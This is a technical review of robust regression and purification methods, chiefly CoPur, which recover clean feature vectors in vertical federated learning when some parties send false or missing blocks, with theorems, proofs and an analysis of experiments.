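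The user must choose q. If q is smaller than the true number of corrupted blocks, at least one corrupted block stays in every fit and can move the answer without limit. If q is larger, the algorithm also discards uncorrupted blocks, and the remaining ones may no longer determine z. The guarantee still holds when q is too large, provided the eigenvalue condition holds at that q. A cautious choice is therefore the largest number of corrupted parties that the server's redundancy can support.

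### Attackers who adapt to the data

Some successors of TORRENT tolerate far more corruption, but only if the attacker is oblivious, meaning that it chooses the errors without seeing the coefficients, the true values or the noise. Such errors are as likely to pull the estimate one way as the other, so they largely cancel when there are many readings. In *Adaptive Hard Thresholding for Near-optimal Consistent Robust Regression*, Suggala, Bhatia and colleagues (2019) proved that against such an attacker, the estimate from their algorithm, AdaCRR, converges to the true coefficients as the number of readings grows, even if the corrupted share approaches 100%. AdaCRR sets a new cutoff each round, at a residual size where few readings lie, and adds some randomness near the cutoff.

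They also showed why dropping a fixed number of readings is not enough at such levels. In their example, the true slope is zero and an oblivious attacker adds 1 to 80% of the readings. From some starting slopes, the 20% of readings that TORRENT keeps lead back to the same wrong slope, so TORRENT never reaches the true slope.

An adaptive attacker sees everything before it chooses its corruptions, and the limit of one half applies again. Noise also limits accuracy, even at low levels of corruption. Suggala and colleagues point out that if an adaptive attacker controls a share α of readings with noise of size σ, no method can guarantee an error much below ασ, however many readings there are. A party that knows the server's matrix and coordinates with others is an adaptive attacker, so the guarantees for corruption near 100% don't apply to it.

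*A Bayesian Robust Regression Method for Corrupted Data Reconstruction* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses prior knowledge to resist adaptive attacks. Its simpler algorithm, TRIP, adds a penalty for moving away from a rough earlier estimate z₀, which makes it harder for false readings to distort the first few fits. Fan and colleagues applied it to 20 million power readings from a satellite's solar panels, of which 20–30% were outliers, and suggest taking z₀ from a period with few outliers. By their approximate formula, the proven tolerable share of false readings rises only from about 0.4% to about 1.1% when the prior carries as much weight as all the readings together. If z₀ is wrong, a heavier penalty also biases the result towards it. They cite a much higher limit of 23.9% for ℓ1 regression, from Karmalkar and Price, so the convex method has the stronger guarantee against adaptive attacks.

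### Corrupted moments in a dynamical system

The October 2026 paper *RobustLDS* applies both kinds of thresholding to one problem. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi want to learn the matrix A in x(t+1) = Ax(t) + noise from a single recording in which an attacker has replaced the state at s of the T time steps. This corrupts at most 2s of the prediction errors x(t+1) − Ax(t).

This problem is harder than the regression problem so far because a false state appears on both sides of the equation, as a wrong reading at one step and a wrong coefficient at the next. A huge coefficient could dominate the fit, so Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi first discard every pair of consecutive states with an entry above a limit r. One of their estimators then adds an ℓ2,1 penalty on the corruptions, which leads to block soft-thresholding. Another allows at most 2s nonzero blocks and keeps the longest residuals as the corruptions,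 which is hard thresholding. Both estimators alternate thresholding with a least-squares fit of A.

Their error bound covers only the penalised estimator. It assumes that the system is stable, that A has only k nonzero entries, that the user knows the sum of their absolute values, and that the noise is Gaussian. The attacker must choose the corrupted times without looking at the data, but may then put anything there. For states with n entries, the squared error in A is at most of the order of

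k/T + ns/T,

apart from logarithmic factors. A longer recording reduces the first term. The second stays the same if the attacker corrupts a constant share of the times, and it grows with the size of the state. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi expect that s/T in that term could be replaced by its square if the aim is only to learn A.

In their simulations, A was a 50 × 50 matrix with 150 nonzero entries, the recordings had 50 to 800 time steps, and up to 10% of the states, at random times, had large random errors. Ordinary least squares was among the least accurate methods. A third approach, which gives each time step a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights along with A, was the most accurate at 10% corruption. The hard-thresholding estimator was a close second, ahead of the penalised one, so the estimator with the proof was not the most accurate. The hard-thresholding estimator must also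 be given s.

### When the unknowns are sparse too

Sometimes z has few nonzero entries, for instance when each clean vector combines a few patterns from a large collection. Recovery may then be possible with fewer readings than unknowns. *Robust Sparse Signal Recovery with Outliers* (Xu, Li and Zheng, 2026) presents an algorithm for this case based on least absolute deviations, another name for ℓ1 regression.

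The algorithm moves z in the direction that lowers the ℓ1 loss, using only the sign of each residual. It then keeps only the largest entries of z and makes about ten further adjustments to them. It keeps one entry in the first round, two in the second and so on, so the user doesn't need to know how many are nonzero. This hard thresholding selects entries of the signal, whereas TORRENT selects readings. The step length is proportional to the sum of the smaller half of the residuals, so large outliers don't inflate it. The algorithm stops when this sum is nearly zero.

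Xu and colleagues assume that the measurement matrix nearly preserves the size of sparse signals, as random Gaussian matrices do, and that somewhat less than half of the readings are false. For a signal with s nonzero entries, the squared error then falls by at least a certain factor in each round from round s on. The abstract states that recovery is exact within s rounds, but the theorem proves this only for signals whose nonzero entries are of similar size. In one typical setting, the theory also requires a step-length coefficient between about 1.4 and 3.3, but the researchers used 6 in their experiments because it worked better.

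The tests used 1,000 readings of 5,000 unknowns. When ten entries were nonzero and half the readings were corrupted, the algorithm recovered all 100 signals in an average of 4.5 seconds. An earlier method, which was given the number of nonzero entries, recovered 5% of them and took 9.6 seconds. Recovery with half the readings corrupted was possible only because the errors were random and not coordinated. The outliers were also single readings rather than blocks. For block-sparse attacks, the natural change would be to replace each residual's sign with the residual block divided by its length, but Xu and colleagues did not test this.

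### Choosing a method

With only a few parties, the server may not need any of these algorithms, because it can try every possible set of corrupted parties. With ten parties, three corruptions and blocks of 32 numbers, trying all 120 sets takes well under a second. No method tolerates more corruptions than this exhaustive search.

For larger systems, reweighted least squares is a sensible default. It needs only an ordinary least-squares routine, doesn't require an exact value of q, and reaches the ℓ2,1 minimum in a few dozen rounds. ADMM makes more sense when the server cleans many vectors with the same U, because it can reuse the prepared calculation, or when U is too large for repeated weighted fits. If the honest blocks are noisy, block soft-thresholding with a fixed λ is useful because λ can reflect the known noise level.

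Hard thresholding suits very large problems in which corruptions are rare and obvious and the server has a reliable upper limit on q. It is also useful as a last step after a convex method. In the example where Huber's method gives 1.25, the false block has a residual of 99.75 and the others have residuals of 0.25, so dropping the block with the largest residual and refitting gives exactly 1. Starting from the convex solution also avoids the problem in the two-unknown example, where the first least-squares fit gave an uncorrupted sensor as large a residual as the false one.

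All three families can fail when the sensors have very different scales. In the example with gains of (10, 1, 1, 1, 1), reweighting and ADMM converge to the wrong ℓ1 minimum, and hard thresholding drops an honest sensor. All three succeed if the server first rescales the readings as described earlier.

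## Recovery when clean features lie on a learned manifold

The methods described so far need a matrix U that describes every clean vector. CoPur, the method of Liu and colleagues, replaces U with an autoencoder trained on clean embeddings, so the set of clean vectors can be curved. The server still looks for a clean vector that differs from the received vector in as few blocks as possible. The recovery condition keeps its form but is harder to check, and the minimum is harder to find.

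### How CoPur works

Liu and colleagues assume that nobody attacks the system during training. The parties and the server first train the parties' networks together. The server then collects clean embeddings and trains an autoencoder, with encoder E and decoder D, to reproduce them. The reconstruction of an embedding l is R(l) = D(E(l)). The server trains its classifier on the reconstructions instead of the original embeddings because the classifier will receive reconstructions later.

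According to the *Supplemental Material for CoPur*, the autoencoder has four fully connected layers and compresses each vector to a code of 150 numbers. Its activation function is the leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small constant.

At prediction time, the server receives the blocks h_Ω. If the autoencoder reproduced clean vectors exactly, the server could use ℓ0 decoding:

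minimise the number of blocks i in Ω with lᵢ ≠ hᵢ, subject to R(l) = l.

Missing blocks do not enter the count, and the constraint fills them in. Because this problem is NP-hard, Liu and colleagues replace the count with the ℓ2,1 norm:

minimise Σ_{i∈Ω} ‖hᵢ − lᵢ‖, subject to R(l) = l.

A trained autoencoder hardly ever reproduces a vector exactly, so the final version allows a total reconstruction error of δ:

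minimise Σ_{i∈Ω} ‖hᵢ − lᵢ‖, subject to Σ_{all i} ‖R(l)ᵢ − lᵢ‖ ≤ δ.

If l̂ is the solution, the server passes R(l̂) to the classifier. When there is no attack and no block is missing, the solution is the true vector l*, which meets the constraint and makes the objective zero.

In practice, the server runs two searches by gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the cost fastest:

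1. It varies l′ to reduce Σ_{i∈Ω} ‖hᵢ − R(l′)ᵢ‖, so every candidate R(l′) is an output of the autoencoder. It stops after 100 steps, or earlier if the gradient becomes shorter than 0.1.
2. Starting from R(l′), it varies l to reduce Σ_{i∈Ω} ‖hᵢ − lᵢ‖ + τ Σ_{all i} ‖R(l)ᵢ − lᵢ‖, with τ = 1,000. The penalty takes the place of the constraint.

By the triangle inequality, the objective values at l* and at its reconstruction R(l*) differ by at most δ, so a good candidate among the autoencoder's outputs is already close to the server's target. Liu and colleagues found that ten steps of the second search were enough, and each test case took a few seconds.

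### The four theorems

Let v be the difference between any two different outputs of the decoder, and let B be any set of q received blocks. Liu and colleagues prove four recovery theorems:

| Theorem | Attack | Reconstruction error of l* | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | missing blocks | zero | Σ_{i∈Ω} ‖vᵢ‖ > 0 for every v | l* is the only solution |
| 2 | missing blocks and up to q false ones | zero | Σ_{i∈Ω∖B} ‖vᵢ‖ > Σ_{i∈B} ‖vᵢ‖ for every v and B | l* is the only solution |
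| 3 | missing blocks | at most δ | Σ_{i∈Ω} ‖vᵢ‖ > 2δ for every v longer than Δ | R(l̂) is within Δ of R(l*) |
| 4 | missing blocks and up to q false ones | at most δ | Σ_{i∈Ω∖B} ‖vᵢ‖ − Σ_{i∈B} ‖vᵢ‖ > 2δ for every B and every v longer than Δ | R(l̂) is within Δ of R(l*) |

Theorem 1 requires any two clean vectors to differ in at least one block that arrived. Theorem 2 applies the earlier range-space condition to the received blocks and to a set that may be curved. In both theorems, l* is the only solution of the counting problem and of the ℓ2,1 problem. Theorems 3 and 4 allow small reconstruction errors, and the server then recovers the clean vector only approximately.

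### Proof of Theorem 2

The proof uses the same argument as for a subspace. Let B be a set of q received blocks that includes all the false ones. Take any other vector l with R(l) = l, and let v = l − l*. Both l and l* are outputs of the decoder, so the condition applies to v. The residual of l has length ‖vᵢ‖ in each received block outside B and, by the triangle inequality, at least ‖eᵢ‖ − ‖vᵢ‖ in each block of B. The cost of l is therefore at least

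Σ_{i∈Ω∖B} ‖vᵢ‖ − Σ_{i∈B} ‖vᵢ‖ + Σ_{i∈B} ‖eᵢ‖.

By the condition, this is greater than Σ_{i∈B} ‖eᵢ‖, the objective value at l*, so l* is the only solution of the ℓ2,1 problem. As with a subspace, the condition also implies the 2q rule for the received blocks, so l* is the only solution of the counting problem. The proof does not assume that the clean set is flat or that the problem is convex.

### Small reconstruction errors and the smoothed classifier

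The proof of Theorem 4 follows the same steps but compares the reconstructions R(l) and R(l*). The candidate l and l* may each be up to δ away from their reconstructions. Each gap can reduce the cost difference by at most δ, so the condition requires a margin of 2δ. Any candidate whose reconstruction is more than Δ from R(l*) then has a higher cost than l*, so it cannot be the solution.

For example, suppose ten parties all send the same embedding. If each block of v has length a, then v has length √10·a, and with q false blocks the margin is (10 − 2q)a. The theorem therefore holds with

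Δ = √10·δ/(5 − q).

This is about 0.8δ for one false party, 1.6δ for three and 3.2δ for four. Unlike the attacker's perturbation, this error is limited.

Randomised smoothing needs such a limit because it keeps the prediction constant only within a certain distance of an input. If that distance is at least Δ at R(l̂), the smoothed classifier gives R(l̂) and R(l*) the same label. The attack then does not change the prediction, although the prediction may still be wrong. Liu and colleagues found that smoothing usually changed accuracy under attack by less than 1%. They reported results for the ordinary classifier, so the system they tested lacked the last step of this guarantee.

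### Differences concentrated in a few blocks

Liu and colleagues describe the recovery condition as a preference for differences that are not "spiky", where a difference v is spiky if most of its length is in one or a few blocks. In the treadmill example, the clean vectors for running and sitting differ only in the watch's block, so the condition fails with a single false party. When every party sends the same embedding, the length of every difference is spread evenly across the blocks. If 10% of the parties are then corrupted, the other 90% account for 90% of that length, and the leverage constant is 0.9.

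On a curved set, the condition can hold for some clean vectors and fail for others. Suppose three parties each send one number, and the decoder maps a code t between 0 and 1 to (t, t², t³). If the true code is 0.5, the clean vector is (0.5, 0.25, 0.125). If an attacker changes the first number to 0, the received vector is at ℓ2,1 distance 0.5 from the true vector but only 0.375 from (0, 0, 0), so minimizing this distance does not recover the true vector. Near t = 0, vectors on the curve differ mainly in their first number, which gives party 1 too much influence.

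If the true code is above about 0.62, the condition holds for every pair that includes the true vector, and the minimum is correct whichever single party is false. Theorem 2 requires the condition for all pairs, so it does not apply to this system, but its proof uses only pairs that include l*. A server could therefore have a guarantee for some cases without having one for all of them.

Checking all pairs is difficult for a real network. Liu and colleagues suggest a simpler test for decoders whose last layer has no activation function. If W is the weight matrix of that layer, every difference between two outputs has the form Wz. The condition therefore holds if the leverage constant of W, calculated over the received blocks, is above one half. This test can be too strict, because the vectors Wz may include many differences that the earlier layers can never produce. It also requires calculating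 the leverage constant for blocks, which Liu and colleagues left to future work except in extreme cases such as identical embeddings. They describe the complexity as very high even for single readings.

The condition is demanding for the paper's own networks. In the experiment with tagged images, four parties each send 60 numbers, and the autoencoder's code has 150. Any two blocks together contain 120 numbers, and a continuous function cannot map 150-dimensional codes to 120 numbers without giving some different codes the same result. Unless the decoder's full outputs are identical for all such codes, some outputs agree in two blocks and differ only in the other two. By the 2q rule, the server then cannot always correct even one false block. Theorem 2 can cover this system only if the trained decoder in effect uses 120 dimensions or fewer.

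With the smartphone data, ten parties each send 32 numbers. If the decoder uses all 150 dimensions, the same argument rules out a guarantee against three false parties, because removing six blocks leaves only 128 numbers. It does not rule out a guarantee against two false parties. CoPur still outperformed the other defences when Liu and colleagues tested attacks by three and four parties. This is compatible with the lack of a guarantee, because a decoder can produce many vectors that no real data would give, and the tests used only a few attacks.

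### Why not use a single pass through a network?

Manifold projection, which several earlier defences used for images, passes the received vector through the autoencoder once and gives R(h) to the classifier. When the clean set is flat, the projection error grows in proportion to the attack, as shown earlier. There is no reason to expect a smaller error when the set is curved, because the encoder computes its code from all the blocks, including the false ones, and training controls its behaviour only on clean vectors. An attacker can choose a block far outside the range of the training data, and the reconstruction may then be far from l*.

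CoPur instead uses the same autoencoder to try many vectors near the clean set, comparing each one with the received blocks. The vector with the lowest loss can fit most blocks perfectly and one very badly, which lets the server disregard that block. A single pass through the autoencoder has no step that allows this.

Another possibility is to train a network to turn corrupted vectors into the true ones. Liu and colleagues discuss one such purifier network, which Naseer and colleagues trained on attacks of limited size. Here the attacks can be any size and can affect any small set of parties. Liu and colleagues consider it "highly doubtful" that a network could learn to undo all of them.

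This doubt is about training, since a function that turns every corrupted vector into the true one exists whenever the condition of Theorem 2 holds. If all the parties send the same embedding, the function can simply take the median of each coordinate. But training a network on examples would not guarantee that it had learned such a function, and an attacker could look for inputs on which the network failed.

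### How much the certificate covers

Liu and colleagues call CoPur "certifiably robust". Their theorems are correct, but they assume more than the experiments establish. Besides the condition on pairs, the theorems require the server to find the global minimum. The sum of block lengths is convex, but the set of vectors that satisfy R(l) = l usually isn't, so the search can stop at a local minimum where the sum is larger.

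The curve (t, t², t³) shows how an attacker could exploit this. Suppose the true code is 0.8, so the true vector is (0.8, 0.64, 0.512), and party 1 sends −100. For codes between 0 and 1, the cost is

100 + t + |t² − 0.64| + |t³ − 0.512|.

The objective has its global minimum, 100.8, at the true code. It also has a local minimum of about 101.15 at t = 0 and rises to about 101.34 at t = 1/3, so a gradient search that starts below 1/3 moves to 0 and stays there. If the server starts from the point on the curve nearest to the received vector, the false −100 puts the start at t = 0. The size of the false value does not change where the global minimum is, but it can determine whether the search finds that minimum.

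The server can sometimes detect such a failure. If the received blocks satisfy the 2q rule, any clean vector that differs from h in at most q blocks must be the true one, however the server found it. In the example, t = 0 matches none of the three received numbers, so the server should try another starting point, while t = 0.8 matches two. With a real autoencoder the matches are only approximate, so the check also requires a bound on how far apart two clean vectors can be when they nearly agree in most blocks. The check replaces the assumption about the global minimum, but it still depends on a condition on pairs of clean vectors.

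Theorem 4 also assumes that the true vector has a reconstruction error of at most δ. The server cannot check this during an attack because it does not have the true vector. It can measure the errors on clean test data, but an unusual genuine reading might have a larger one. The implementation also replaces the limit δ with a penalty, and Liu and colleagues do not report values of δ and Δ for which they verified the condition. CoPur's guarantee is therefore conditional, and CoPur does not calculate how many false parties each prediction is certain to withstand.

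### Compressed sensing with generative models

CoPur belongs to a line of work that uses a neural network instead of sparsity to describe plausible signals. In *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017) reconstructed images from fewer measurements than the images have pixels. They used a generator G, a network that, like a decoder, turns a short code z into an image. Given measurements y = Ax* + η, where η is noise, they used gradient descent to find a code ẑ that makes ‖AG(ẑ) − y‖ small.

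For a common type of generator and random measurements, they proved that with high probability

‖G(ẑ) − x*‖ ≤ 6 min_z ‖G(z) − x*‖ + 3‖η‖ + 2ε.

The first term is the error that remains even with the best image the generator can produce. The second comes from the noise. The last allows for an imperfect search, where ε is the amount by which the measurement error at ẑ exceeds the global minimum. The number of measurements must grow in proportion to the length of the code, the number of layers and the logarithm of the number of pixels. In experiments, the method needed five to ten times fewer measurements than the Lasso, a standard method for sparse signals, to reach the same accuracy.

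The proof requires that two very different images from the generator also give different measurements:

‖A(x₁ − x₂)‖ ≥ γ‖x₁ − x₂‖ − δ.

Here γ is a positive constant and δ a small allowance. *From Approximation to Emergence* presents this condition as the generative-model counterpart of the restricted isometry property for sparse vectors. The condition has to refer to differences directly because the difference between two plausible faces is not a plausible face, whereas the difference between two sparse vectors is still fairly sparse. If A deletes the missing blocks, this condition serves the same purpose as those in Theorems 1 and 3.

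The method of Bora and colleagues does not protect against false blocks, because its error bound includes the size of the noise. The final measurement error is an upper limit on ε, so a small value shows that the search succeeded. But under an unlimited attack, the total error is large even at the correct answer, so the server has to count the blocks that fit instead.

Jalal, Dimakis and colleagues (2020) later added resistance to false measurements in *Robust Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*. They divide the measurements into small batches, compare how well two candidate codes fit each batch, and take the median of these comparisons, so a minority of corrupted batches cannot determine the result. The method can also handle errors in the matrix A. They prove that it withstands a sufficiently small constant fraction of corrupted measurements, but they too assume that the search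 comes close to the optimum.

The method requires most batches to be able to distinguish any two images, which they can do because the measurements are random mixtures of all the pixels. Using each party's block as a batch would not give the same guarantee, since a heart-rate sensor, for example, cannot distinguish two people who differ only in walking speed.

Jalal and colleagues also note that failures of generative methods are hard to detect. When a sparse method fails, it typically returns a vector that isn't sparse, but a good generator returns a realistic image even when the image is wrong. In their tests with face images, methods including ℓ1 minimisation could return faces that looked little like the original. CoPur carries the same risk because the classifier can treat a wrong reconstruction as an ordinary clean vector. The server should therefore compare the reconstruction with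 the received blocks before relying on it.

*Outlier Detection using Generative Models with Theoretical Performance Guarantees* (Yi, Le and colleagues, 2018) is the closest predecessor of Theorem 2. Four years before CoPur, Yi, Le and colleagues proved the 2q rule for counting and the range-space condition for ℓ1 minimisation, both for generators and individual false measurements. They credit both conditions to earlier work by Xu, Wang and others on power networks. CoPur's theorems extend these results to blocks and missing data, and allow for reconstruction error.

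In one experiment, Yi and colleagues added three errors of between 5,000 and 10,000 to random measurements of handwritten digits. The ℓ1 methods reconstructed the digits from 100 measurements, while the Lasso and least-squares methods failed. With five false measurements, Yi and colleagues needed at least 25 measurements to reach a certain accuracy, and with 50 false ones they needed about three times as many. To guard against local minima, they ran the search for each digit from ten random starting points and kept the best fit.

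Dhar and colleagues model a signal as G(z) + e, where e is sparse. They treat e as a genuine feature of the signal that the generator cannot produce, and they aim to keep it. CoPur splits the received vector in the same way but discards e as an attack. If a genuine reading is unusual in only one block, the server cannot tell from the equation alone whether e is a feature or an attack.

### Later work on the two assumptions

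In an expanded version under the same title, Yi, Gao and colleagues (2023) proved that some networks do meet the condition on all pairs. Their generators have leaky ReLU activations and random normal weights, and each layer is larger than the one before by a fixed factor. With high probability, the true code is then the only solution to ℓ1 minimisation, for every true vector and every set of false entries up to some positive fraction of the total. They also give a version of this result for the ordinary ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero.

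The leaky ReLU makes the proof manageable because it can shrink the difference between two numbers only by a limited factor. The difference between two outputs is therefore similar to a random matrix multiplied by the difference between the inputs to the last layer. Multiplying by a random matrix spreads this difference over many entries, so no small group of entries can account for half the length of the output difference.

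This result supports the idea behind CoPur but does not guarantee recovery with its autoencoder. The theorem shows that the tolerable fraction is positive but does not give its value. If ten parties send blocks of equal length, that fraction must be at least 10% to cover one corrupted party. Unlike random weights, a trained decoder's weights also reflect real relationships between the parties. If only one party measures heart rate, an accurately trained decoder will produce some outputs that differ mainly in that party's block, a concentrated difference that random weights avoid.

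In *Sparse Error Correction from Nonlinear Measurements with Applications in Bad Data Detection* (2011), Xu, Wang and colleagues went further for a system with known equations, estimating the state of an electrical power network from nonlinear measurements, some of them false. Their algorithm repeatedly replaces the equations with a linear approximation and solves a convex problem. They derived conditions under which it converges to the true state and used semidefinite programming, a type of convex optimisation, to verify those conditions. A comparable check for a trained autoencoder would make CoPur's certificate much more meaningful.

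*A Linearly Convergent GAN Inversion-based Algorithm for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal, 2023) addresses the assumption about the global minimum. It models an attacked image as the output of a generator plus a combination of known attack patterns, and its algorithm alternates between updating the generator's latent code and updating the attack. Each block in the model is a group of attack patterns for one combination of image class and attack type, rather than a part of the image supplied by one of several parties.

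They proved that the error shrinks by a fixed factor each round if the gradient's norm is always at least a constant μ times the distance to the true solution. Under this assumption the gradient can be zero only at the solution, so the iterations cannot get stuck elsewhere. The theorem that includes a block-sparsity penalty uses a similar assumption and shows that the objective approaches its global minimum, but not that the minimizer is the true image.

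Earlier proofs required generator weights that behave almost like random ones. Thaker and colleagues report that one of these proofs needs a measure of deviation from randomness to be below 1/d⁹⁰ for a code of length d, which is less than 10⁻²⁷ even when d is 2. Their own assumption is more flexible, and it held in their simulations with one-layer generators, including one with weights far from random and an average μ of 0.013. But they did not verify it for the large generators in their image experiments. Their main theorem also requires a smooth activation function, which excludes the leaky ReLU in CoPur's autoencoder.

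None of these results establishes both assumptions for a trained autoencoder with blocks from different parties, and there is some reason to doubt they hold in practice. *Robust Federated Inference* (2025) describes CoPur's purification as vulnerable to stronger attacks and very sensitive to the magnitude of its inputs. If the condition of Theorem 2 held and the search always reached the global minimum, the magnitude of the false blocks would not affect recovery.

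## How purification performed in experiments

In the original 2022 tests, CoPur was usually the most accurate method under attack, but its lead over the next-best method ranged from 19 percentage points to almost nothing. Liu and colleagues computed their attacks without accounting for the purification step. CoPur did much worse when later researchers tested it with other attacks and other data.

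### The 2022 tests

The first dataset, ExtraSensory, contains smartphone and smartwatch recordings collected by Vaizman and colleagues. Liu and colleagues used one volunteer's recordings, with the first 1,721 samples for training and the remaining 465 for testing. At one sample a minute, this is about 36 hours of data, less than eight of them for testing. The model predicted whether the person was sitting. The ten parties, numbered 1 to 10 in this order, were the phone accelerometer, gyroscope, magnetometer, watch accelerometer, compass, location, audio, phone state, environment (such as light and air pressure) and time of day.

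The second dataset, NUS-WIDE, contains web images with text tags. Each case has 634 image features and 1,000 text features, and the model classifies it as buildings, grass, animal, water or person. Parties 1 and 2 split the image features, and parties 3 and 4 each hold half of the text features. The training set has 60,000 cases.

The tests used a targeted and an untargeted attack. In the targeted attack, the corrupted party pushed the prediction towards the opposite label on ExtraSensory and towards "grass" on NUS-WIDE. The untargeted attack was feature-flipping, usually with an amplification factor of 10.

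Liu and colleagues compared CoPur with seven alternatives:

- no defence
- manifold projection
- randomised smoothing, with a majority vote over 1,000 noisy copies
- a version of smoothing that adds noise only to the false blocks
- randomised ablation, which takes a majority vote over predictions from random subsets of the parties
- adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked examples
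- a version of adversarial training that attacks one random block at a time

Some of these methods used information that a real server would not have. The second kind of smoothing used information about which blocks were false, and adversarial training used the attacker's target label. Liu and colleagues also tuned every method on held-out training data.

None of the seven rival methods combined block sparsity with a linear subspace, as the ℓ2,1 method with a fixed matrix U does. The tests therefore can't show whether CoPur needed a neural network to describe the clean set.

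### Accuracy under attack

The table gives robust accuracy (the percentage of test cases classified correctly under attack) and its spread. The last two rows contain no false blocks. Most of the figures come from *Supplemental Material for CoPur*.

| Dataset and attack | No defence | Manifold projection | Best of the other five defences | CoPur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUS-WIDE, party 4 targeted | 4.5 ± 0.3 | 81.3 ± 1.2 | 65.3 ± 5.3 (ablation) | 83.7 ± 0.9 |
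| NUS-WIDE, party 4 flips | 68.4 ± 17.5 | 64.3 ± 11.1 | 80.8 ± 2.5 (adversarial training) | 82.1 ± 0.7 |
| NUS-WIDE, party 4 targeted, 1 missing | 4.2 ± 0.4 | 70.7 ± 2.5 | 60.9 ± 1.3 (ablation) | 71.8 ± 2.0 |
| NUS-WIDE, party 4 flips, 1 missing | 61.7 ± 15.6 | 52.1 ± 16.7 | 73.6 ± 4.6 (ablation) | 74.1 ± 2.3 |
| ExtraSensory, party 10 targeted | 40.4 ± 16.9 | 53.6 ± 35.7 | 59.6 ± 27.5 (ablation) | 79.0 ± 5.0 |
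| ExtraSensory, party 10 flips | 69.6 ± 8.8 | 75.0 ± 4.4 | 78.9 ± 6.8 (adversarial training) | 82.6 ± 2.7 |
| ExtraSensory, party 10 targeted, 1 and 7 missing | 25.2 ± 17.3 | 65.6 ± 6.6 | 61.0 ± 28.6 (ablation) | 71.6 ± 9.0 |
| ExtraSensory, party 10 flips, 1 and 7 missing | 60.1 ± 6.2 | 68.8 ± 8.2 | 69.8 ± 11.5 (ablation) | 80.1 ± 4.0 |
| ExtraSensory, 1 and 7 missing | 78.9 ± 3.1 | 81.5 ± 0.7 | 82.4 ± 3.7 (ablation) | 82.2 ± 2.0 |
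| ExtraSensory, no attack | 83.5 ± 0.7 | 86.2 ± 0.8 | 84.9 ± 3.7 (adversarial training) | 85.7 ± 0.4 |

On NUS-WIDE, a targeted attack by a single party reduced the undefended model's accuracy to 4.5%. CoPur reached 83.7%, while a single pass through the same autoencoder reached 81.3%. Most of the protection in this test therefore came from the autoencoder, and the search for a block-sparse explanation added only 2.4 points.

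The gap was much larger on ExtraSensory, where CoPur reached 79.0% accuracy and manifold projection 53.6%. But manifold projection's results had a spread of 35.7 points, which suggests that it worked well in some runs and failed in others. Its accuracy rose to 75.2% when parties 7 and 8 also stopped sending data. Losing two honest blocks should not help, so the 53.6% is probably not a reliable estimate. CoPur's smaller spread is stronger evidence in its favour than the exact size of the gap.

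The small test set adds to the uncertainty. If the 465 cases were independent, an accuracy near 79% would have a standard error of about two percentage points. Successive minutes in one person's day tend to be alike, so the true uncertainty is larger. The tests also don't show how well CoPur would work for a different person.

Adversarial training worked well against feature-flipping but failed against the targeted attack, scoring 8.0% on NUS-WIDE and 19.8% on ExtraSensory. The version that trained on one false block at a time scored 0.0% on ExtraSensory, so the attacker reversed every correct prediction. These results fit Liu and colleagues' doubts about training a network to undo unlimited changes.

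In another experiment on ExtraSensory, parties 8, 9 and 10 flipped their features, and the amplification factor, which sets the attack's strength, was raised from 1 to 20. The other methods lost accuracy as the factor grew, while CoPur remained much more accurate than they were. With the factor fixed at 10, CoPur was very accurate against three attackers. Its accuracy dropped clearly when party 7 joined them, but it was still the best method. The accuracy of adversarial training already dropped sharply with three attackers.

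Classification accuracy measures recovery only indirectly, because the server can predict the right label from a wrong feature vector. Liu and colleagues therefore also compared the reconstruction from the attacked vector with the one from the true vector in 1,000 NUS-WIDE cases, measuring the distance between them. Under feature-flipping, this distance was much smaller for CoPur than for manifold projection in almost every case. The same was true in six tests in which one party flipped its features and another sent nothing. These measurements are the most direct evidence that using block sparsity improves recovery.

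### Where the lead disappears

CoPur's lead almost disappeared on NUS-WIDE when party 1 was missing and party 4 was false. Against the targeted attack, CoPur scored 71.8% and manifold projection scored 70.7%, a difference smaller than the spread of either result. Against feature-flipping, randomised ablation came within half a percentage point of CoPur.

The 2q rule explains why this case is so hard. When one block is false and another is missing, the rule requires any two clean vectors to differ in all four blocks. Each party's 60 numbers must then determine the entire clean vector on their own, which half of an image's text features cannot be expected to do. CoPur still classified more than 70% of the cases correctly because predicting one of five labels requires less information than recovering the vector.

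When blocks were missing and none were false, CoPur had no consistent advantage. With only the audio block missing on ExtraSensory, it scored 86.1% and manifold projection scored 86.2%. With audio and phone state missing, both scored 85.5%. This is expected, since there was no false block for the search to reject. Even the undefended model scored 84.2% and 83.2%, respectively.

Without any attack, CoPur scored 85.7% on ExtraSensory, compared with 86.2% for manifold projection and 83.5% for the undefended model. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement over the undefended model to the autoencoder, which can remove some of the ordinary noise in the sensor readings.

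When the data are complete and clean, CoPur's exact solution is the received vector itself, so CoPur should in theory give the same predictions as manifold projection. Their accuracy differs slightly because the program uses a penalty instead of the limit δ, and the penalty can move the solution away from h even when h is correct.

CoPur takes a few seconds per case on one graphics processor (GPU), which is fast enough for a system that recognises a person's activity once a minute but too slow for one that controls a moving vehicle.

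### Which parties were false

The theory requires protection against the worst set of q parties, but the experiments covered only a few sets. In the single-attacker tests on ExtraSensory, the false party was always party 10, which supplies the time of day. The three flipping parties supplied phone state, environment and time of day. This is one of 120 possible groups of three, and it contains no motion sensor.

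Motion sensors matter most for deciding whether someone is sitting. Liu and colleagues observe that the phone accelerometer is more useful than the phone's state. In CoPur's results, accuracy fell from 86.1% to 82.2% when the accelerometer was missing as well as the audio. A false accelerometer block would probably do more damage than a missing one. An attacker who controlled the accelerometer, the gyroscope and the watch would leave the server with very little intact information about movement.

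On NUS-WIDE, the false block always came from one of the two text parties. The tests therefore do not show how well text features can correct false image features.

These choices don't invalidate the comparison, because every method faced the same attackers. But CoPur withstood one particular group of three false parties out of ten, and another group of three might defeat it.

### Attacks that take purification into account

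The formula for the targeted attack also ignores the defence. Liu and colleagues have the attacker choose its blocks h_adv to minimise

ℓ(f({h_adv, h_benign}), y_A),

where f is the server's classifier, h_benign contains the honest blocks, y_A is the target label and ℓ measures how far the prediction is from that label. The attacker follows the gradient of this expression with respect to h_adv, as if the classifier received the false blocks directly. With CoPur in place, the classifier actually receives R(l̂), the purified vector. Neither the paper nor its supplement describes an attack computed through the purification step.

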